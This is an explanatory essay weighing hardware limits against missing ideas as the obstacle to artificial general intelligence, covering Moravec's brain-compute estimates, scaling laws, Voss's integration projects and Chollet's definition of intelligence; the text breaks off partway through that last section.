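# Is computing power or missing knowledge the main obstacle to general machine intelligence?

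## The two halves of the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine system that matches a typical human across cognitive tasks such as reasoning, learning, planning and understanding other people. Computers beat people at arithmetic from the start, and later at chess and Go, but came nowhere near that breadth. Researchers have long disagreed about why. Some think the problem was hardware, because for decades computers performed far too few operations per second to support anything like a mind. Others think it was missing knowledge, because nobody knew what program a powerful enough computer should run, and perhaps nobody knows now.

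The dispute contains two claims. The hardware claim is that computers are, or soon will be, powerful enough for general intelligence. The knowledge claim is that people already have methods that would produce general intelligence on powerful enough computers. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. Showing that a data centre does more arithmetic than a brain doesn't show whether anyone knows how to use it. A list of things that current systems do badly doesn't establish that an idea is missing, because too little computing power could cause the same failures.

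Each claim can be true or false, which gives four combinations.

| | People know what to run | People do not yet know what to run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware is sufficient | AGI is feasible now; what remains is money, engineering and a decision to build it | AGI waits for a discovery that nobody can date, and could follow quickly after it |
| Hardware is not yet sufficient | AGI becomes feasible when compute reaches the required level, so growth trends suggest a date, unless growth stops first | AGI needs both, and comes no sooner than the later of the two |

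A hardware overhang exists when there is enough hardware for general machine intelligence but the necessary knowledge is missing. This case is the hardest to forecast because people can extrapolate the growth of compute but not the timing of discoveries, and the machines needed to exploit a discovery would already be in data centres.

How much hardware is sufficient depends on the method, so a better method can move the world from the bottom row of the table to the top without any new chips. Researchers already have a full mathematical description of a supremely intelligent agent, called AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, describes AIXI as an agent that by definition achieves the best possible average score over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. But AIXI is incomputable, which means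 no computer, however large, can run it exactly. The knowledge claim is therefore only interesting when it concerns methods that work on hardware people could build.

Three views dominate the argument. The hardware view is that people largely understand the pieces of intelligence and weak computers were the main obstacle, so enough compute brings AGI within reach. The missing-ideas view is that researchers have yet to discover something essential, and applying more compute to present methods will fall short. The hardware-limits view is that computers will stop improving before they reach the level AGI needs. Some people hold both of the last two views.

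### How compute is measured

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.52. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Multiplying FLOP/s by the number of seconds a machine runs gives the total FLOP, just as multiplying speed by time gives distance.

A recent case shows the conversion. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, at a site in Texas. Suppose that each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) and that the run lasts 100 days. Both figures are assumptions, not OpenAI's numbers.

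- Rate of the whole cluster: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ FLOP/s
- Length of the run: 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds
- Total: 10²⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The total is proportional to each assumption, so cutting the run to 50 days would halve it. A single chip would need about 27,000 years to perform the same number of operations, so the total alone doesn't determine whether a project is feasible.

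Training compute is the total used to produce a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when someone runs it, including any reasoning before it answers. Estimates of the brain's computing power are rates, so they bear most directly on inference. Hardware could be sufficient for training or inference but not both. For example, a company might train an AGI and then find that each copy costs more to run than a human employee. That cost would probably fall if current trends continue. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four or more per year. At a factor of four, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

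Part of that fall comes from better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a developer doubles its hardware while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. For the field as a whole, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors:

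1.5 (compute per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 11.25

They round this down to 10 and warn that each factor is uncertain, so their product is even more uncertain. Better chips are the smallest of the three factors. Much of what people call hardware progress has been companies buying more hardware.

These factors allow a rough estimate of how long AGI would take if people already knew what to run and lacked only the machines. If AGI needed 1,000 times today's effective compute, a figure invented for illustration, the wait would be three years at tenfold growth a year. With no further gains in algorithms, growth would slow to about fourfold a year and the wait would be five years. If spending also stopped rising, only better chips would add compute, at 1.5 times a year, and the wait would be about 17 years. The range shows how much such a forecast depends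 on spending and algorithms as well as on chips.

### How a current system is made and used

The knowledge claim is about methods, and in 2026 one family of methods dominates. The core of a frontier system is a large language model. This is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. A developer makes and uses such a model in roughly four steps.

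Training begins with prediction. The developer collects an enormous amount of text and other data and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. For the text "The capital of France is Paris", the error is about 0.15 bits if the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and about 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01. The program shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error and repeats this across all the data.

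It is not obvious that a task as narrow as predicting the next word should lead to general intelligence. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that it does. He says that predicting the next word well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity. In the same article, Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet first. Bach expects such a system to be more compact than a person and to learn better from far less reading. His objection concerns the method's efficiency and leaves open whether the method could still produce general intelligence with enough compute.

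After prediction training, the model goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, and a checking program, a person or another model scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike prediction training, which teaches a model to continue text as its writers would have, reinforcement learning can reward a solution that no writer ever produced. It also creates new training data, which Genewein and colleagues think may make up for a shortage of good text. Machines increasingly do the scoring. According to Fried, OpenAI described Astra as its first model whose training relied on other models for a significant part of the supervision.

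When people use the finished model, its parameters normally stay fixed, but the time it works on a question can vary. Developers have models write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes abandoning it. Every token of this reasoning uses inference compute, so a developer can get better answers on many problems by using more compute, without further training.

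The last step is the harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. The harness passes the model a request and a list of available tools. The model outputs an instruction, such as to run code or open a file. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again, repeating this until the job is finished. Notes saved to a file can carry information from one session to the next without any change to the model's parameters. OpenAI says that Astra, with such a harness, can lay out a circuit board in design software or fill in a draft tax return.

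Engineers wrote the prediction objective, the rule for adjusting parameters and the harness, but the skills came out of training. A defender of the knowledge claim therefore needs to say only that people know a procedure that produces intelligence, and can admit that nobody could write the result by hand.

Even people who use this procedure disagree about whether it is enough. According to *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, an article by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the DeepMind report argues that scaling up current methods alone will not reach AGI. Researchers are trying to add nearly unlimited context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), more robust decision-making and continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills after training without losing old ones. People who think computing power is the main obstacle can call these additions engineering,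 but to those who think ideas are missing, they look like the very discoveries that have yet to be made. Much of the disagreement is about which description is right.

### What counts as AGI

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, and he ended a briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". That month the leaders of Google DeepMind used the phrase "As we near AGI" when they introduced the DeepMind Institute, the laboratory's outlet for essays. Musser recalls that Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already announced AGI's arrival in 2023, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. These people disagree partly about what the machines can do, but a large part of their disagreement is over how to define AGI.

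Genewein and colleagues give Google DeepMind's working definition of AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a companion effort at the laboratory, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to make that measurable. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They treat a score above the median on all ten as a landmark, but don't declare it the threshold for AGI.

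"Most tasks" and "all ten faculties" are quite different standards. If the ten faculties varied independently from person to person, only one adult in 1,024 would beat the median on every one. They are correlated, so the real share is higher, but most people would still fail this test, even though it sounds like it only requires being "as good as an average person".

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the standard. They score ten equally weighted domains, drawn from a leading theory behind human intelligence tests, and count only a total of 100% as AGI. They leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how because they want to measure one educated person's mind, not the ability to run an economy. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

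A hypothetical system that equals a well-educated adult in nine of those ten domains but cannot store a single new memory may well perform at or above the human median on most cognitive tasks. It would then qualify as AGI under Google DeepMind's definition, but it would score 90% and fail under that of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to judge AGI claims, similarly argues that the real systems of 2025 miss the educated-adult standard because it requires parity in every domain. The 90% also depends on how the scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares scores under a range of averaging rules, and the choice of rule makes a large difference for a system with uneven scores. With a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, the hypothetical system's total drops from 90%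 to zero.

Evaluators must also choose what to test. If the forgetful model runs inside software that saves notes and looks them up later, it may pass a memory test that it used to fail. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose its inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, and they distrust tests that it could pass by compensating for a weakness. By that standard, the saved notes may be a workaround for the model's poor memory.

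The standard for AGI also determines which part of the table describes the present. Someone who reads "most tasks" leniently can argue that AGI already exists, which would mean that current hardware and knowledge are both sufficient. If the standard includes lasting memory, the same machine can be judged to fall short, and we still have to work out whether more compute would fix this or the method is wrong.

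## The case that hardware was the main obstacle and the pieces are known

The hardware view rests on the premises that weak computers were the main obstacle to machine intelligence and that people already have all, or nearly all, the pieces of an intelligent system. Few writers have argued for both with equal care. The roboticist Hans Moravec concentrated mostly on the hardware, while Peter Voss and Ben Goertzel, two of the three people who coined the term AGI in 2002, concentrated mostly on the pieces.

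### Moravec's slow machines

In the 1970s Moravec was at Stanford, trying to write a program that could steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to run it on tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change had helped. Many of the improvements he had in mind would have made it 10 or 100 times slower, turning hours into days or weeks, so he couldn't reasonably try them.

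In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) concluded from this work that the computers in AI laboratories were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match nervous systems at the things people do most naturally, such as seeing and hearing. He thought researchers had stopped talking about the gap, partly because nobody could do anything about it and partly because admitting it might cost them their funding.

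To estimate the computing power needed for vision, Moravec started with the eye, which handles about ten images a second. He judged the visual cortex thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as edge detection, to each image. That makes 10,000 operations on million-pixel images every second. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, took at least 160 seconds to do one such operation, so by this estimate it was at least 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times too slow. He divided this by ten, because a program can skip operations that a particular part of the picture doesn't need, and rounded the result to 100,000.

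He also calculated how fast the brain's state can change, ignoring what the brain is doing. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch every millisecond. This gives 40 × 10¹² bits a second, against about 8.5 × 10⁶ for the PDP-10. The ratio is nearly 5 million, though he called it "about a million". These estimates are rough, but even if he had overstated the gap a hundredfold, the machines would still have been at least a thousand times too slow.

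Moravec thought missing knowledge was a smaller problem than hardware. Octopuses, birds and mammals evolved clever behaviour largely independently and with different brain structures. If evolution found intelligence several times by trial and error, he reasoned, engineers should be able to find it too. He compared AI with early aviation. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect design, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers learn aerodynamics fastest by flying bad aeroplanes. In his account, researchers need powerful hardware both to run the finished mind and to do the experiments that lead to one.

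A powerful engine can push a badly shaped object through the air even if nobody understands lift, but a powerful computer does nothing until somebody gives it a program. Moravec answered that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed and were merely too slow to run. The aviation argument therefore depends heavily on a claim about what researchers already knew.

### The retina calculation

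Twenty years later, Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) presented his best-known estimate. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did similar work. He measured computer speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

- The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. That is 10 million detections a second.
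- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10 million × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

A single AI chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the rate in the earlier training example, would perform about ten times as many operations per second as Moravec thought a whole brain required. He counted instructions rather than FLOPs, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. By his estimate, the hardware premise now looks comfortably true.

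The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the one from retina to brain. He scaled by volume, but his paper also gives neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would lower the estimate a hundredfold, to 1 million MIPS. The estimate could also be too low. It assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and Moravec conceded that it probably wouldn't be enough to simulate the individual neurons. Later estimates by other methods span several orders of magnitude.

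Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS at chess, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would mean the two players brought about equal computing power to the game, as well as equal skill. But he had not measured Kasparov's efficiency independently. If it was 1/1,000, the same match would imply a far more powerful brain. The chess result is therefore consistent with the retina estimate but does not confirm it.

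### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

An obvious objection to blaming hardware is that AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990, even though computers became vastly faster. If speed was the problem, the faster computers should have helped.

Moravec replied that AI researchers never got the extra computing power. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold over those three decades, but the power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. It stayed there because budgets per machine fell about as fast as the price of computing. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, AI programs ran on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, when American defence agencies were spending freely after Sputnik, then on $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that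 decade.

By 1990 a machine with 1 MIPS cost $1,000, and budgets could hardly fall further. The power available to AI programs then started to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read printed text, recognise continuous speech and drive cars across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years.

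Chess is the closest thing AI history has to a controlled test of the effect of better hardware. Computer companies kept lending chess programmers their best machines because a famous match brought good publicity, while for decades other AI researchers had no such access. Chess programs improved steadily, from terrible play in the 1950s to the defeat of Kasparov. Moravec attributed this progress to a handful of good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

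This is a good answer to the objection, and it makes the failures of 1960 to 1990 much weaker evidence for missing ideas than they first appear, but it doesn't show that the ideas were complete. The methods changed in the 1990s along with the machines. Moravec noted that text-reading programs of the late 1980s, running at about 10 MIPS, used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while programs with more than 100 MIPS could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Faster computers made learning practical, but researchers also had to know how to make a program learn. Chess also differs from most of life because it has fixed rules that a programmer can write down completely.

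Moravec thought that sufficiently powerful hardware also had to be cheap. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason for anyone to devote one to imitating a single person. He wrote that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable". He expected powerful enough machines to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

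### Which methods can use the power

Moravec's history doesn't show which kinds of program benefit from faster machines. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, addressed that question in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay many AI researchers now know. He argued that over 70 years the most effective methods have been general ones that can use ever more computation, and that these have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge of a subject.

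He attributed the pattern to the length of a research project. Over a year or two, a researcher's computing power hardly changes, so the natural way to improve a program is to add what people know about the task. This works, and it is satisfying. Over a slightly longer period, computers become much faster, but the added knowledge makes the program complicated and harder to scale, and its performance levels off. A simpler method that seemed wasteful at the start then overtakes it.

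In chess, deep search on special hardware beat methods that tried to capture how good players think. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Neural networks have since continued this shift from built-in knowledge to computation. Computer vision researchers once used methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, and they have now replaced those with neural networks too.

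Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. He thought researchers should build in those methods rather than their own theories of space, objects or other minds, because the world is too complex for anyone to write down.

This strengthens the hardware view in a way Moravec's estimates couldn't. It makes the knowledge premise much easier to satisfy, since people only need to know how to make a machine learn and search. But it isn't an argument that present methods of learning and search are good enough for AGI. The vision networks he praised use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and somebody had to come up with that idea. His examples are also all successes. A count of the general methods that researchers scaled up and then abandoned would help show how reliable the lesson is, but the essay doesn't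 give one.

### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the more specific claim that the right learning method already exists. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, once people have a neural network design that scales and can handle many kinds of data, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks. In the weak form, which the essay attributes to DeepMind at the time, AGI needs several different algorithms, and researchers must find them one by one, as if rebuilding a brain module by module, before scaling each one up.

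The essay was a response to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 but used much the same design. Given a few examples in its input, GPT-3 could do a new task, such as translating or unscrambling anagrams, without further training, and nobody had designed that ability into it.

The essay also offers a theory of why training a model only to predict text might produce reasoning. A model that predicts one character at a time by guessing at random has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers that to about 5, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People score about 0.7. Most of the improvement comes from learning things nobody would call intelligence. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the average error by less than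 0.02 bits. To remove the last few tenths of a bit, a model must keep track of who is alive, what happens to ice cream in a freezer and what one character believes about another. Once the model has learned the easier patterns, training can lower the error further only by rewarding reasoning.

The essay acknowledges that this could have failed. Learning to reason might have required more text than exists or impossibly large models, or performance might have levelled off before models gained some essential ability. It responds that GPT-3 continued the trend set by smaller models. The essay also suggests that older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that the newer transformer design mainly made training cheaper. If so, compute mattered more than the transformer, which most people credit.

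In 2004 the author thought Moravec's style of argument looked like numerology, because nobody had a general algorithm that improved when given more compute. By 2020 the author had changed position and wrote, "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who went further and said that the ideas were all there, and that researchers had lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

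Those two statements differ on when the ideas became available. If the algorithms came after the compute, the knowledge premise was false when Moravec was writing, and cheap computing helped make it true. In Sutskever's version, the ideas were there all along. The first reading fits better with the 2004 doubts. It also gives supporters of the hardware view a useful reply to people who say ideas are missing today, which is that more compute may help researchers find them.

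### Scaling laws

The bet on scale had measurements behind it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes and recorded their average prediction error, which researchers call the loss. The loss fell along smooth curves, which they described with power laws. For compute, when the developer chooses the best model size for the budget and has enough data, the law is

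L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is small, steady gains require large increases in compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. Similar formulas hold for the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095.

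Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The details of the design mattered surprisingly little. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent. Performance depended strongly on scale and only weakly on design, which was close to ideal evidence for people who thought hardware was the obstacle. The trends also helped laboratories plan, because they could train small models, extend the curve and estimate the loss they would reach with a much larger budget.

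Kaplan and colleagues used their scaling law to recommend how to allocate compute, but their recommendation was wrong. They advised developers to put most of any increase into larger models and relatively little into more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and the amount of data should grow equally.

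| With ten times the compute | Increase in model size | Increase in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | about 3.2 times | about 3.2 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the earlier team's use of one schedule of step sizes for every run. A training program adjusts a network's parameters in large steps at first and in smaller ones towards the end. A reading from the middle of a long run, while the steps are still large, therefore underestimates how well a shorter run would do if its steps shrank by its end. The earlier experiments also relied mostly on much smaller models.

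To test their recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it learned from 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did clearly better on a wide range of tests, and it needed less compute to run because it was smaller.

They also fitted a formula with a floor:

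L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and the data grow. E stays, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a writer will put next. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later reconstructed part of the data and disputed the precision of the fitted constants, but the rule of growing model and data together survived. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. Developers now often train past that ratio, because a small model with extra training costs more to produce than a larger model of equal quality but less to run.

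The scaling laws are probably the best evidence for the hardware premise, but they are measured regularities, and Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory of why they hold. The laws also concern prediction error, and no formula converts a given loss into a given ability to plan or learn. Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggested that a smooth curve might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on the same compute budget because its developers had knowledge that Gopher's developers lacked.

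### Voss and Goertzel: assembling what exists

The scaling hypothesis assumes one scalable method. An older version of the knowledge premise is that several components are known but somebody must put them together properly. Voss, an engineer and entrepreneur, made this case in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), eighteen years before GPT-3. He believed that hardware was no longer the obstacle, and wrote that the technology of 2002 was adequate for building practical AGI systems, given the right design.

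Voss's design requires a few basic abilities. The system must remember and recognise patterns, relate them to one another, learn and perform actions, evaluate feedback against its goals and adjust its own settings. Voss held that language, logic and abstract thought grow out of these abilities without further components. He pointed to the modest genetic and evolutionary distance between people and other higher animals, and reasoned that if small changes turned an ape into a person, most of the difficulty must lie in reaching the ape. He therefore advised researchers to leave language and formal logic until later and first build something with the learning ability of a higher primate or a young child.

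Voss described his main innovation as the selection and integration of established technologies. His planned tests were deliberately modest: watching security monitors, naming objects in a scene, and finding a way through a maze. Other programs had already done each of these, but Voss wanted one system to do them all without task-specific programming.

He offered a four-step caricature to explain why almost nobody was building it. Of all AI researchers, 80% don't believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% think human-level machines are impossible or very far off. Of those still left, 80% work on narrow projects for career or commercial reasons, and of those who remain, 80% have a poor theory. That would leave 16 people on the right track in a field of 10,000 researchers.

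Two passages in the same essay qualify this position. Voss listed several crucial technologies that he considered badly under-researched, including learning continuously without a teacher and handling patterns that unfold over time. This weakens the claim that the pieces were known. In 2002 he thought the available hardware was sufficient for a working prototype, but he expected that "very substantial resources" would be necessary to bring the system up to human levels of storage and processing.

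Goertzel also wanted to combine existing algorithms, and still wanted to in 2018. Different methods of learning and reasoning would work on one shared store of knowledge, so that one could help when another got stuck. Novamente, his project at the time of Voss's essay, combined a network in which activity spreads between related concepts with a system for explicit reasoning about logic, causes, space and time.

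Voss thought this was a mistake. In a section he wrote with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, he objected that Novamente's designers had written much of its high-level reasoning by hand. Its symbols might therefore have no connection to anything the system had perceived, and it might break in situations its designers hadn't foreseen. Voss wanted the system to get all its knowledge from interacting with an environment. This disagreement is serious for the view that the pieces are known, because two of its leading supporters, who knew each other's work well, could not agree on whether hand-built reasoning was one of the pieces.

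### The remaining gaps, one at a time

A more recent argument starts from what existing models can't do. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examined the domains in which GPT-5 fell short of a well-educated adult, using the definition of AGI that Khoja had developed with Hendrycks and others. They asked whether closing each gap would take ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models (which OpenAI released in 2024), or a change as deep as the arrival of pretrained transformers.

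They placed almost every gap in the ordinary category, for reasons of varying strength. Some of their best evidence was that one company had already done much better than another. For example, OpenAI's models often invented answers to obscure factual questions, but Anthropic's did so far less often, which suggests that known methods can reduce the problem. Likewise, a small company called Sesame had better voice models than the largest laboratories, so the laboratories were probably weak at sound because they hadn't made it a priority.

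Khoja and Hiscott argued that people had mistaken models' trouble seeing puzzles for an inability to reason about them. Two results support this. Models did worse than most people on a visual IQ test, but the best ones beat most people when given the same puzzles as text. Models also performed much worse when the picture of a puzzle was enlarged without changing its logic.

Khoja and Hiscott's case is weaker for intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledged that researchers such as Yann LeCun expect this to need a more fundamental advance. They replied that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, which is true but could be said of almost any gap.

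The exception on their list is continual learning. A long input can imitate memory for a while, but they didn't think this would work over weeks or months. They said continual learning needed a breakthrough, though probably one close to existing ideas, such as letting a model update its parameters while it works. So even in this optimistic account, one important piece is still undiscovered, and much depends on whether it turns out to be as close to existing ideas as they expect.

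### Waiting for machines or for assembly

These authors reach similar conclusions from premises that partly conflict. Moravec thought AI had to wait for cheap machines, while Voss, writing four years later, thought the machines were ready and someone still had to assemble the parts. Voss ran his prototype on an ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. A processor like that performed a few thousand MIPS, enough on Moravec's scale to match a few retinas. Moravec thought matching a whole brain would take 100 million MIPS and 100 million megabytes of memory, about 200,000 times the memory Voss had.

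AGI requires both enough computing power and the knowledge to use it. If somebody had given Moravec a machine with 100 million MIPS in 1998, researchers would have had neural networks and learning algorithms to run on it, but not the transformer, internet-sized collections of text or the evidence that training on them would produce general abilities. They would have had more computing power than they knew how to use, and might have needed years of experiments to learn. If Voss's design was right in every detail and Moravec's estimate was also right, the PC would have demonstrated the principle on a few toy problems but lacked the computing power for harder ones, and an observer could easily have blamed the design.

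This also means that people can't simply add together the supporters of each premise. Sutton's argument counts against Voss's plan to engineer the basic functions of a mind explicitly, even though both favour systems that learn for themselves. Voss, in turn, rejects the method the scaling hypothesis relies on. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) called it extremely unlikely that large language models would grow into AGI with minor enhancements, because they don't learn in real time and lack robust reasoning. The paper still took ChatGPT's success as a sign that hardware might no longer be a major bottleneck.

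### What became of the integration projects

When advocates of this view tried to assemble the parts they considered available in 2002, the work turned out to need a good deal of new engineering. Goertzel's Novamente led to OpenCog, an open-source project that began in 2008. In 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, a network intended to let separate AI programs use one another's services. He later started to rebuild OpenCog under the name Hyperon, largely because the old software was hard to scale up.

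Voss's project has a longer commercial history. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography *Peter Voss*, he ran his company Adaptive A.I. from 2002 to 2017 and launched another, Smart Action, in 2008 to sell the technology. *Concepts is All You Need* (2023) describes the successor system, Aigo, as the product of 20 years of use in research and commercial conversation software. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss says an AGI prototype gave impressive demonstrations around 2019. The company then turned to call centres and added many hand-written rules to make the system reliable there. The commercial version has brought in more than $100 million.

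Voss calls that turn the "Narrow AI Trap". A team under pressure for quick results uses its own intelligence to write rules that solve the customer's problem, and the system becomes no more intelligent. He says his company entered the trap "with eyes wide open". In late 2024 it returned to AGI, removed the hand-written rules and began teaching the system as one teaches a child. Voss reports that a team of 12 has brought the system to roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, on a single off-the-shelf computer. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), the February announcement of a talk by Voss, still described the upgrade to human level as under way.

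Voss and Jovanović attribute the long delay to the fact that no project has yet had both the right theory and enough money, rather than to hardware or a missing discovery. Companies want impressive demonstrations, academics want publications, and existing tests reward narrow skill, so an early general system would score badly and struggle to attract funding. They also criticise other projects in their own tradition for being too modular and inefficient and for lacking a deep theory of learning.

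Some of this is surely right, since 12 people are very few beside the staff of a large AI laboratory. But outsiders can't easily tell a project that lacks money from one whose design doesn't work. Investors tend to fund methods that show steady gains, and language models attracted billions of dollars after small versions improved predictably with scale. Voss has not published a comparable scaling curve for Aigo. He estimates that about 50 more people could finish the job in 18 to 24 months, and he sees no fundamental theoretical problem left to solve.

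## The case that essential ideas are missing

Many prominent researchers disagree with Voss. They think at least one theoretical problem remains unsolved, and that it blocks the large language model companies as much as it blocks him. They accept that more compute has made models better, but deny that any amount of it would be enough to reach general intelligence.

Even a large increase in compute can do little for brute-force search. If a problem offers 35 choices at every step, about as many as a chess player usually has, a program that tries every sequence of n steps must examine 35ⁿ of them. Since 35² is 1,225, a thousand times more compute lets it look less than two steps further ahead. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on virtually every realistic problem, chess included, and that the real gains came from knowing where to search. The dispute is over whether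 present training methods will keep supplying that knowledge or someone must discover a better way to learn.

The researchers who think essential ideas are missing come from different parts of the field. François Chollet designs tests of reasoning, Yann LeCun won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, Gary Marcus is a psychologist, and Rodney Brooks builds robots. Sutton agrees with them, which may surprise readers of *The Bitter Lesson*.

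### Skill and the ability to acquire it

AI researchers usually judge a system by how well it performs a task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that this measures the wrong thing, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill by programming in enough knowledge or giving the system enough practice. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess but could not have learned draughts on its own.

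Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. The definition takes into account the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (the data or practice it received) and the difficulty of generalisation (how far the tasks depart from anything it has met). Without the weights and averages, his formula comes down to

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

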